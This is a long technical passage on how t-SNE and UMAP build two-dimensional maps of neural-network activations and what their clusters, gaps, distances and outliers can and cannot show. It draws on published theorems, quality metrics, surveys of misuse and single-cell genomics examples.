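This loss penalizes a map more for separating neighbours than for placing distant points together. Suppose three activations A, B and C lie in a row. The pairs A–B and B–C each hold 49.5% of the total affinity, and A–C holds the remaining 1%. One map keeps A beside B but places C far away, so that A–B holds 98% of the similarity on the map and the other pairs hold 1% each. Another map puts the points in an equilateral triangle, which makes A and C look like neighbours. The loss is 1.59 for the first map and 0.36 for the second.

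The difference arises because the formula multiplies each pair's error by its affinity $p_{ij}$, which is large for true neighbours and close to zero for a false pair. The formula penalises a false pair indirectly, because the similarities on the map must add up to one, so any similarity given to the false pair leaves less for the true ones.

We can also write the loss as

$$C = \text{constant} - \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log w_{ij} + \log \sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}$$

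Bringing neighbours closer lowers the middle term, and moving any two points apart lowers the last one. Differentiating with respect to the position of point $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})\, w_{ij}\, (y_i - y_j)$$

The program repeatedly moves each point a small step against this gradient. Point $j$ attracts point $i$ if the two are less similar on the map than in the activations ($p_{ij} > q_{ij}$) and repels it if they are more similar.

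In the original procedure, the points start as a tiny random cloud. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which is called early exaggeration. This pulls each cluster tight and leaves empty space between clusters, so they can move past one another. The loss has many local minima, so a different start can lead to a different map.

Van der Maaten and Hinton applied t-SNE to 6,000 handwritten digits. The map separated the ten digits almost perfectly and arranged the 1s by their slant. For photographs of rotating objects, t-SNE drew many of the rotations as closed loops, but it bent the loop when an object looked similar from the front and the back.

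The first version of t-SNE compared every point with every other, which made it impractical beyond about 10,000 points. Van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, reduced the computation from order $n^2$ to order $n \log n$, which lets t-SNE map millions of points. The better of his two approximations treats a distant group of points as a single point.

### UMAP's graph and its stated loss

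McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology and category theory, but the program itself works on a weighted graph. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input (15 by default) and gives the link from $i$ to neighbour $j$ the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the activations and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program picks $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$.

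When $k = 4$, the weights must add up to 2. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 get weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and neighbours at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40 get the same weights.

McInnes and colleagues justify this rescaling by assuming that the data lie evenly on a manifold, which is a possibly curved surface that looks flat from close up. If the points seem sparse in one region, the theory attributes this to the way we measure distance there, and so each point gets its own ruler. These rulers can disagree about the same pair of points, and the program reconciles them with

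$$v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}\, v_{i|j}$$

If we read each link's weight as a probability, the combined weight is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in the two directions combine to 0.6.

The rescaling removes information about density, much as t-SNE's bandwidths do. A variant called densMAP, covered in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021), adds a term to the loss that favours preserving the local density around each point, so sparse regions take up more room on the map.

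On the map, UMAP measures similarity with a curve close to t-SNE's:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^{2b}}$$

The default settings give $a \approx 1.93$ and $b \approx 0.79$, and setting both to 1 would give t-SNE's curve. UMAP doesn't divide these similarities by their total. It compares each one directly with the weight in the graph, using the cross-entropy

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} \left[ v_{ij} \log \frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}} \right]$$

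The first part of the sum penalises separated neighbours, as in t-SNE. The second part penalises false neighbours directly. A pair with no link has $v_{ij} = 0$ and adds $-\log(1 - w_{ij})$ to the loss, which grows without limit as the two points approach each other. In theory, UMAP should be much stricter than t-SNE about placing unrelated inputs side by side.

With 10,000 inputs there are about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them without a link, so UMAP uses a shortcut called negative sampling. It picks each link with probability $v_{ij}$ and pulls its two ends together. Each time, it also pushes one end away from a few points drawn at random, five by default.

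### The loss UMAP actually minimises

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated what this shortcut does on average. The attraction is exactly what the stated loss calls for, but the repulsion is far too weak. In place of $1 - v_{ij}$, which is 1 for nearly every pair, the weight on the repulsive part is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{(d_i + d_j)\, m}{2n}$$

where $d_i$ is the total weight of the links at point $i$ and $m$ is the number of random points per link. (Strictly, the average updates don't correspond to any loss until the program also pushes the randomly drawn points, a change that hardly affects the maps.) The total $d_i$ usually stays close to $\log_2 k$, or 3.9 with 15 neighbours. With 10,000 inputs and the default settings, $r_{ij}$ is therefore about 0.002, one five-hundredth of the stated repulsion, and it keeps shrinking as the dataset grows.

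We can see what this does to the map by asking which similarity minimises the true loss for a single pair. The answer is

$$w_{ij}^* = \frac{v_{ij}}{v_{ij} + r_{ij}}$$

This is 0 for a pair with no link, but 0.98 for a link with a weight of only 0.1. UMAP computes finely graded weights, then pulls all linked points towards almost the same position, whatever their weights. The weights still affect how often each link pulls, but most of the information that remains is which points are neighbours.

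Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The data were already two-dimensional and UMAP started from the original layout, so it only had to leave the points in place. Instead, it squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. By the stated loss, this result was worse (about 70,000) than a layout with all the points far apart (about 63,000).

They also replaced the graph weights with the similarities UMAP would compute from the original picture, so that leaving every point in place would be a perfect solution. UMAP moved the points anyway, but this time widened the ring and bent it into curves. The true loss explains the reversal. Every point is now linked to every other, which raises $r_{ij}$ to about 0.5. The target similarity then falls below the actual similarity for close pairs and above it for distant ones, so neighbours are pushed apart and distant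 points are pulled closer.

The most telling test used gene activity in cells from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the weights, giving each cell's farthest neighbour in the graph the strongest link and its nearest the weakest. The map looked much the same, which suggests that the weights matter little, and they thought it might even be slightly better. With either set of weights, one group of cells formed a thin strand, although a PCA plot clearly showed it spreading in two dimensions.

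UMAP's theory uses the assumption of evenly spread data, the local rulers and the topology to justify the weights, but the program largely ignores the weights. The theory therefore can't explain why UMAP's maps are useful, and it isn't a reason to trust them more. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that the maps are useful because weakening the repulsion happens to balance it with the attraction. There are many more unlinked pairs than linked ones, so repulsion would have dominated under the stated loss.

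*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) later used the same shortcut to connect the two methods. t-SNE divides each similarity by the total over all pairs, which is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points. The paper shows that negative sampling amounts to dividing by a fixed number instead, the number of pairs divided by $m$. For the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, we calculate that this number is roughly 70 to 140 times t-SNE's total. To offset the larger divisor, the similarities between neighbours have to be much higher, so neighbours must move closer together.

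This is why UMAP draws tighter clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them, which is the most visible difference between the two kinds of map. Damrich and colleagues produced a range of maps of the digits by changing the fixed number, including close matches to both t-SNE's and UMAP's. Because the tightness of UMAP's clusters comes largely from the sampling scheme, it would be a poor basis for any claim about the network.

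### Settings that change the map

Before t-SNE or UMAP can run, someone has to choose the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the starting layout. These choices can change a map as much as switching between the two methods.

Perplexity in t-SNE and the number of neighbours in UMAP set how large a neighbourhood the method considers around each point. In the example with 800 inputs, a perplexity of 30 covers only part of each cluster of 100. At 150, the bandwidths have to widen until they reach the nearest cluster, which differs only in feature 2, and the two clusters will start to attract each other. With UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, the graph splits into eight unconnected pieces. It then contains no information about which clusters are close to each other, so their arrangement on the map cannot come from the graph.

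The openTSNE documentation page *Preserving global structure* describes perplexity as a trade-off, with low values favouring local detail and high values favouring the overall layout. McInnes and colleagues describe UMAP's neighbour count in similar terms. They warn that low values can turn sampling noise into apparent structure, as happened when they mapped random points from a solid cube, which has no finer structure.

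**Minimum distance** is a UMAP setting that controls how tightly points can pack together on the map. UMAP fits $a$ and $b$ to a target curve that stays at 1 up to the minimum distance and then decays. The activations don't determine the setting's value, and McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic".

**The distance measure.** Both methods begin with distances between activations, and there is more than one way to measure these. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine dissimilarity looks only at the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

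$$D(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

In the toy spam filter, email C is about equally far from A and B by Euclidean distance, but cosine dissimilarity puts C much closer to B (0.14) than to A (0.61). The right measure depends on whether the length of an activation is meaningful in that layer. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, mention both measures for recordings of brain activity and use cosine for one of their own methods.

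A poor measure of similarity also limits what even a perfect map could show. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped photographs of 40 people and found that some people's pictures split into two clusters, usually because of differences in head direction, expression or glasses. They point out that one person's pictures may not form a natural group when compared pixel by pixel.

**PCA beforehand.** Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 principal components before running t-SNE, to save time and suppress noise. This is often harmless, but a feature that the network uses can fall outside the leading components, as the previous section showed, and no t-SNE setting can then recover it. McInnes and colleagues found that PCA preserved most of the important structure in a dataset of mouse cells but destroyed much of it in a collection of object photographs. UMAP can run on the full data,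 so it is easy to check whether reducing the data first matters.

**The starting layout.** UMAP has a reputation for preserving the large-scale arrangement of data better than t-SNE, and an influential 2019 comparison on cell data by Etienne Becht and colleagues supported this view. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, noticed that the comparison had started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from an informative layout. Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that computes positions from the eigenvectors of the neighbour graph, had produced that layout. Kobak and Linderman reran the comparison with both kinds of start for each method.

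The scores below are correlations, where 1 is perfect, on the three original datasets. "Distances" compares distances on the map with distances in the data, and "Repeatability" compares maps of random subsamples with the map of the full data.

| Method and start | Distances | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
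| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The starting layout made far more difference than the choice of method. In a simpler demonstration, Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a torn tangle from a random layout, but both produced a circle from an informative one. They conclude that there is no evidence that UMAP's algorithm itself preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE's, and they recommend informative starting layouts for both methods.

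Both methods mainly pull close neighbours together. If, as this result suggests, good large-scale structure appears only when the starting layout already contains it, then most of that structure comes from the PCA or Laplacian eigenmaps used to make the layout. A reader who wants to know how the big groups relate to one another might do better to look at the PCA plot.

*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) still repeats the older belief that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. PaCMAP, a newer method, addresses global structure through its loss, which pulls neighbours together, pushes distant points apart, and also attracts pairs at intermediate distances. This last attraction is strong at first, to set the overall arrangement, and falls to zero by the end of the optimisation.

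The random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. In t-SNE, it determines the points' starting positions if those are random. In UMAP, it also affects the approximate search for neighbours and the sampling of links and repelling points, so runs with different seeds can produce different maps of the same data even from the same starting positions. Fixing the seed makes a map reproducible, but no more representative of the maps that other seeds would give.

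Van der Maaten and Hinton reported that the quality of t-SNE's solutions varies little from run to run. This is compatible with the low repeatability scores above, because two layouts can have almost the same loss and still arrange their clusters differently. Van der Maaten and Hinton also saw little harm in making several maps and keeping the best, since the aim is to see the structure of the data at hand rather than to predict new data. This is reasonable if "best" means the lowest loss. But if a researcher runs t-SNE ten times and publishes the plot with the clearest clusters, those clusters are weaker evidence than they appear.

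## What clusters, gaps and outliers in a map can and cannot show

Even when a map wasn't chosen for its looks, a reader has to infer the structure of the activations from the picture. The best-known guarantees for t-SNE cover the opposite inference, from clusters in the data to clusters on the map.

### When real clusters appear

Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari proved such guarantees in 2018, as did George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger in 2019. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) sets out the conditions of both proofs and checks them on a range of datasets.

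Arora's team requires round, well-separated clusters. Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$, large enough that every point has at least 51% of its cluster within it. For some number $\gamma$,

- no two points in a cluster may have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and
- points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least $(1+\gamma \log N)\,b$, where $N$ is the number of inputs and $b$ is the larger of the two clusters' values.

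If no cluster is too small, t-SNE will then very probably show the clusters.

Because $\gamma$ appears in both conditions, loosening one tightens the other. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. If the points in each cluster are almost equally far from one another, $\gamma$ can be 0.1, and the clusters need to be only 1.3 times the typical distance apart. But if a single pair of points lies at a tenth of the typical distance, $\gamma$ must be at least 99, and the clusters must be 26 times the typical distance apart.

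Linderman and Steinerberger instead require every pair of points in a cluster to have an affinity of at least $1/(10Nm)$, where $m$ is the size of the cluster. A curved cluster usually fails this requirement because its ends are far apart. Yang and colleagues found that, at a perplexity of 30, 92% of within-cluster pairs were below the threshold in two crescent-shaped clusters, a common test case, as were 48% in a set of handwritten digits. None of the datasets they checked met the separation condition of Arora's team for any value of $\gamma$ they tried.

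Yet t-SNE maps digits well, as van der Maaten and Hinton showed. It is certain, or nearly certain, to produce a good map when the data meet the theorems' conditions, but it may also produce one when they don't. Activations from a real network probably don't meet the conditions, so the theorems are little help in deciding whether to trust a particular map.

### Strong and weak clusters can give the same map

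Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, studied the inference that readers actually make, from clusters on the map to clusters in the data. They measured the strength of a cluster mainly with the silhouette score. For one input, this is

$$S = \frac{B - A}{\max(A, B)}$$

where $A$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $B$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score averages $S$ over all inputs. A score near 1 means that the clusters are far apart relative to their width, and a score of 0 means that they are barely separate.

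Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset, there are other datasets with arbitrarily weaker clusters for which t-SNE has exactly the same solutions at every perplexity. A solution here is any map where the gradient is zero, so t-SNE stops moving the points.

The proof depends on a cancellation. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two activations, and add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the affinity formula. Every exponential gains the factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels:

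$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The affinities stay the same, and so do the solutions.

One way to add $C$ is to give every input a private extra dimension, in which it has the value $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all other inputs have zero. Any two inputs then differ along two of these dimensions, which adds $C/2 + C/2$ to their squared distance. Suppose that inputs in the same cluster start at distance 1 from one another and inputs in different clusters at distance 3:

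| Constant added | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

In the last row the inputs are almost equidistant, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same clusters as for the first.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were much weaker than the original's, but the two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart. The impostor preserved the order of the distances, so every cell kept the same nearest neighbours. The cancellation is no longer exact if the data is first reduced with PCA, but in their tests, datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps.

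This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the width of a gap to measure how sharply the network separates two groups, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the groups differ. The private dimensions leave the original coordinates intact, so a readout that uses only the original coordinates can distinguish the clusters as well as before. Independent noise in many dimensions has almost the same effect as private dimensions, and Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring such noise may be useful. When they sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the number of dimensions increased, but the map hardly changed.

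Nearly equal distances also make maps unstable. Bergam and colleagues prove that any map t-SNE can produce from a dataset is also a solution for some dataset of the same size whose squared distances all lie within, say, 1% of the same value. Starting from 200 equidistant points, they made deliberately chosen changes of about this size and got strikingly different maps. UMAP was just as unstable on the same points. Random noise would be unlikely to produce any particular map, but distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so a clear cluster may depend on very small differences.

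Separate clusters on a map are reasonable evidence that the inputs in each group tend to be one another's neighbours, but not of how far apart the groups are. A researcher can check whether the inputs are neighbours in the activation matrix.

### Clusters missing from the map

Yang and colleagues found five datasets whose clear clusters did not appear in t-SNE maps. They included radar profiles of forests, measurements of single cells and simulated particle collisions. In each dataset, inputs had high affinities mostly with members of their own group, so the affinity matrix, sorted by group, had dense blocks along the diagonal. In the maps, three of the datasets each formed a diamond of small fragments, the cells formed a nearly uniform ball, and the collisions formed what the researchers call a hairball.

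They then tried to improve the maps of the three smallest datasets. Perplexities from 10 to 150 didn't help, and neither did changing the tail of the similarity curve. Better optimisers usually reached a lower loss, but the main clusters still didn't appear. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, although its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. The problem on these datasets is therefore the loss, so running t-SNE for longer would not solve it.

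Adding a single point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one more point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. In that many dimensions, the original points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the mean. If each is at distance $r$ from the mean, any two are about $1.4r$ apart, so the new point is the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. Much of their affinity then goes to the new point instead of to other points in their cluster.

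At a perplexity of 1, the extra point can make it impossible to tell from a t-SNE map whether a dataset has clusters. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, though several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably. A sample of activations might contain such a point by accident, for instance if a blank image produces activations close to a layer's average.

So if two groups overlap on a map, that is weak evidence that the network fails to distinguish them.

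### Distance, size and density

The distance between two clusters on a map is a poor guide to the distance between them in the activations. Suppose an input has a bandwidth of 1, and two other clusters lie at distances of 10 and 20 from it. Their weights in the affinity formula are $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-200}$. Both are effectively zero, so the affinities can't be used to tell which cluster is closer. The arrangement of the clusters on the map depends mostly on the starting layout.

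The spread of a cluster is no more reliable. Both methods adjust for local density, so a cluster of nearly identical activations can look as spread out as one of loosely related activations. The number of points in a cluster is still meaningful, but it depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing distances or densities with PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), a family of methods that try to reproduce the distances between points. It also mentions densMAP as an option for density.

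### Outliers

An outlier is a point far from all the rest. Bergam and colleagues measure how far by taking the widest empty strip that separates the point from the others and dividing its width by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). They prove that with many inputs, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in any t-SNE solution, no matter how extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

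t-SNE limits how far out an outlier can sit on the map, because its averaging step gives every point a minimum total affinity. If an outlier were very far from the other points on the map, its similarities there would add up to less than its affinities, and the gradient would pull it back towards them.

Bergam and colleagues also mapped 5,050 records of financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hides outliers, tending to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

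Jeon and colleagues nevertheless count finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP. They cite a user study by Jiazhi Xia and colleagues in which people did this better with those two methods than with methods such as PCA. The study and the theorem could both be right, because the theorem only limits how large the gap around an outlier can be, and a viewer can spot an outlier across a small gap. A point that stands apart on the map is worth inspecting, but the activations may have outliers even when the map shows none.

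### Continuous paths

A trail of points suggests that activations change gradually along it. Neighbours on the trail may well be neighbours in the data, as in the loops that van der Maaten and Hinton got from photographs of rotating objects. The trail's overall shape is less reliable. According to Bergam and colleagues, Daniel Im, Nakul Verma and Kristin Branson concluded in 2018 that t-SNE is better at revealing clusters and usually fails to reveal continuous structure.

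The crescents suggest that the reason is how quickly affinities fade along the curve. t-SNE therefore captures each crescent only as a chain of short, overlapping stretches, and the affinities barely constrain how distant stretches line up. This is how a circle can come out as a knot when t-SNE starts from random positions. A break or bend in a trail is therefore weak evidence that the activations jumped or changed direction.

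### A map of news articles

This also applies to maps of a language model's internal vectors. Bergam and colleagues used the model RoBERTa to turn each of 2,225 BBC news articles into a sentence embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the text. The articles form clusters by topic (business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology).

The map still supports the claim that RoBERTa gives similar vectors to articles on the same topic. t-SNE had no access to the topics, so it is unlikely to have grouped the articles by topic unless neighbouring vectors tended to share one. A researcher could confirm this by counting how many of each article's nearest neighbours in the full 1,024 dimensions have the same topic.

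The map doesn't establish that RoBERTa separates the topics sharply, since much weaker clusters could give the same picture. If politics were next to business on the map, that wouldn't tell a reader how closely the two topics are related, and if sport covered a larger area than technology, that wouldn't tell a reader which topic is more varied.

A reader also couldn't conclude from the map that the collection has no outliers. The researchers added 1,100 artificial outliers, each separated from the real articles by 0.8 to 1 times the diameter of the whole collection. The map didn't show them apart from the real articles, and the topic clusters looked as good as before.

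They got the opposite result by adding 220 artificial points, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten random articles. Adding these points halved the silhouette score of the real articles on the map, although no article's vector had changed. Someone who saw only this map might have concluded that RoBERTa represents topics poorly. None of these maps can show whether RoBERTa uses the topic for anything.

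### How often people misread maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers sorted the papers' uses of maps into seven tasks and used earlier evaluations to decide which methods suit each task.

| Task | Suitable methods | Papers using a suitable method |
|---|---|---|
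| Finding neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP | High share |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP | High share |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP | High share |
| Comparing distances between points | PCA, MDS | Much lower share |
| Comparing distances between clusters | PCA, MDS | Much lower share |
| Judging how separate labelled classes are | PCA, MDS | Much lower share |
| Comparing densities | PCA, MDS | Much lower share |

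People use t-SNE and UMAP for many kinds of tasks, including some that don't suit them. t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, while UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. The pattern was similar when the researchers left out papers that predate two well-known guides to reading such maps, from 2016 and 2019.

"Misuse" here means a mismatch between method and task. Jeon and colleagues didn't test whether the papers' conclusions were wrong, and they judged suitability by method alone because almost no paper reported its settings. Their count also depends on the table above, so if the theorem on outliers justifies moving the outlier task to the PCA group, the true rate of misuse is higher.

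Interviews with 12 researchers who use these methods suggest why it happens. Four knew of only t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything less familiar. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, one of whom said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, often one with well-separated clusters. By the exaggeration theorem, that separation is the least trustworthy feature of a map. In the literature, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

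The researchers also interviewed eight specialists in projection methods. Five blamed the popularity of t-SNE and UMAP on their polished software, since alternatives are harder to find and run. Two thought people are drawn to well-separated clusters.

Outside visual analytics, PCA is more common. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that PCA was by far the most used method. In a separate citation count across 20 fields, t-SNE, PCA and UMAP ranked highest overall, though within individual fields UMAP reached the top three only in biology and medicine. Citation counts probably understate how much PCA is used, because it is old and familiar enough that many people use it without citing its source.

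The number of dimensions in the data may explain part of the difference. Among papers that reported it, the average was 12 in physics, 19 in business, 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. A layer of a large network is closer in size to the biological data. t-SNE and UMAP are popular in biology, where researchers argue about how far to trust maps of single cells.

In the four fields, 65% of the papers compared several clusters, while only 7% discussed outliers. Cashman and colleagues often saw people treat distances between clusters on nonlinear maps as real distances. They also found papers that interpreted the axes of such maps, and one that used the four quadrants of a plot to define four clusters. Many papers used visible separation to confirm that their measurements could distinguish known groups.

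Cashman and colleagues also criticise the widespread use of PCA to identify clusters, because user studies have found it less suitable for that task. This criticism seems too harsh when the aim is to confirm that known groups differ. Since PCA never increases distances, groups that are separate on its map are also separate in the data. But it is risky to infer that inputs in one PCA cluster belong together, as the hidden feature in the three-unit layer showed.

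## How the accuracy and stability of a map are measured

Anyone with both a map and the activation matrix behind it can calculate how well they agree, and researchers have invented many measures for this. Some compare neighbours, some compare distances, and some check the map against labels people gave the inputs. The same map can therefore score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Scores for neighbours and distances

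Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the activations, and $M_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours on the map. Neighbour recall is the share of true neighbours that are still neighbours on the map:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_i \left| N_k(i) \cap M_k(i) \right|$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. Recall counts every mistake equally. A false neighbour that narrowly missed the true list costs as much as one from the other end of the dataset.

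Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours according to how far down the true ranking they come:

$$\text{Trustworthiness} = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in M_k(i) \setminus N_k(i)} (r_{ij} - k)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the activations, with 1 for the nearest. The inner sum covers the map neighbours that are not true neighbours. When $k$ is less than $n/2$, the fraction in front scales the score so that the worst possible map gets 0.

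Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the activations swapped, so it penalises points that are neighbours in the activations but not in the map. Trustworthiness falls when a map lays two groups on top of each other, and continuity falls when it splits a group. Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, credit Venna and Kaski with observing a fundamental trade-off between the two measures.

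Other scores compare distances. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two inputs in the activations and $e_{ij}$ for their distance on the map. The distance correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two over all pairs of inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \bar{d})(e_{ij} - \bar{e})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \bar{d})^2 \sum_{i<j} (e_{ij} - \bar{e})^2}}$$

Stress adds up the squared errors and divides them by the squared distances in the activations:

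$$\text{Stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - e_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Some versions take the square root. A perfect map has a stress of 0. Long distances have the most influence on both scores, so a map can do well on them and still scramble close neighbours.

For example, suppose a layer has a single unit, and a one-dimensional map of six inputs places every input correctly except C.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
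|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Position on the map | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 18 |

In the activations, the nearest input to C is D, followed by E, B, A and F. On the map, the nearest input to C is A. Each of the other five inputs has the same nearest neighbour in both, so with $k = 1$ the recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

The one false neighbour, A, has a true rank of 4, which gives a penalty of $4 - 1 = 3$. The fraction in front of the sum is $2/(6 \times 1 \times 8)$, or 1/24, so trustworthiness is $1 - 3/24 = 0.875$. The true neighbour, D, ranks third on the map, which gives a penalty of $3 - 1 = 2$, so continuity is $1 - 2/24$, or about 0.92.

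The distance correlation is 0.72 and the stress is 0.21. Five of the 15 distances involve C, and all five are wrong on the map.

### Scores that use class labels

If the inputs have labels, such as the topic of an article, a researcher can guess each input's label from the most common label among its neighbours on the map. The share of correct guesses is the $k$-nearest-neighbour accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \left| \{\, i : \hat{c}_i = c_i \,\} \right|$$

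where $c_i$ is the label of input $i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ is the guess.

The silhouette score from the previous section also works here, with the labelled classes as the clusters and the distances taken from the map. A related score, adjusted mutual information (AMI), starts by running a clustering algorithm on the map and then compares the resulting clusters with the classes:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\frac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E[I]}$$

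$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much an input's cluster reveals about its class. $E[I]$ is its expected value for random clusters of the same sizes, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the clusters and the classes. Random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

None of these label scores compares the map with the activations. In the example above, suppose A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another. In the activations, C's nearest neighbour is D, which belongs to the other class, so the accuracy with one neighbour is 5/6. The map wrongly places C next to A, which raises the accuracy to 1.

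### The elephant in the single-cell data

A dispute in biology shows how much the choice of score matters. In single-cell genomics, each input is a cell, and each column of the matrix gives the activity of one gene. Biologists usually reduce the data to a few dozen principal components and then draw a map with t-SNE or UMAP.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared t-SNE and UMAP maps with the full gene data for a range of datasets, most of them from mice. They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with its 30 nearest in the full data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of cells on either list. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. By our calculation, this means the maps kept fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours on average. Reducing the data to 50 principal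 components also lost many neighbours, so some of the loss occurred before t-SNE or UMAP ran.

They then ranked cell types by their average distance from one another. The rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data. In one dataset, they also picked out some small groups of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart. UMAP spread both kinds of group over the map in the same way, so a reader couldn't have told them apart.

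These distortions can change a scientific conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged two pancreas datasets with two algorithms. Both algorithms had mixed the cells to a similar degree in the full data, but on the UMAP maps, one seemed to have mixed them well and the other seemed to have left them separate.

Chari and Pachter's best-known test used a method they called Picasso, which trains a network to arrange cells in any shape the user likes, such as an elephant, while keeping some of the distances between them. For three datasets, they scored each map on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the distances between types, and better on the spread. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

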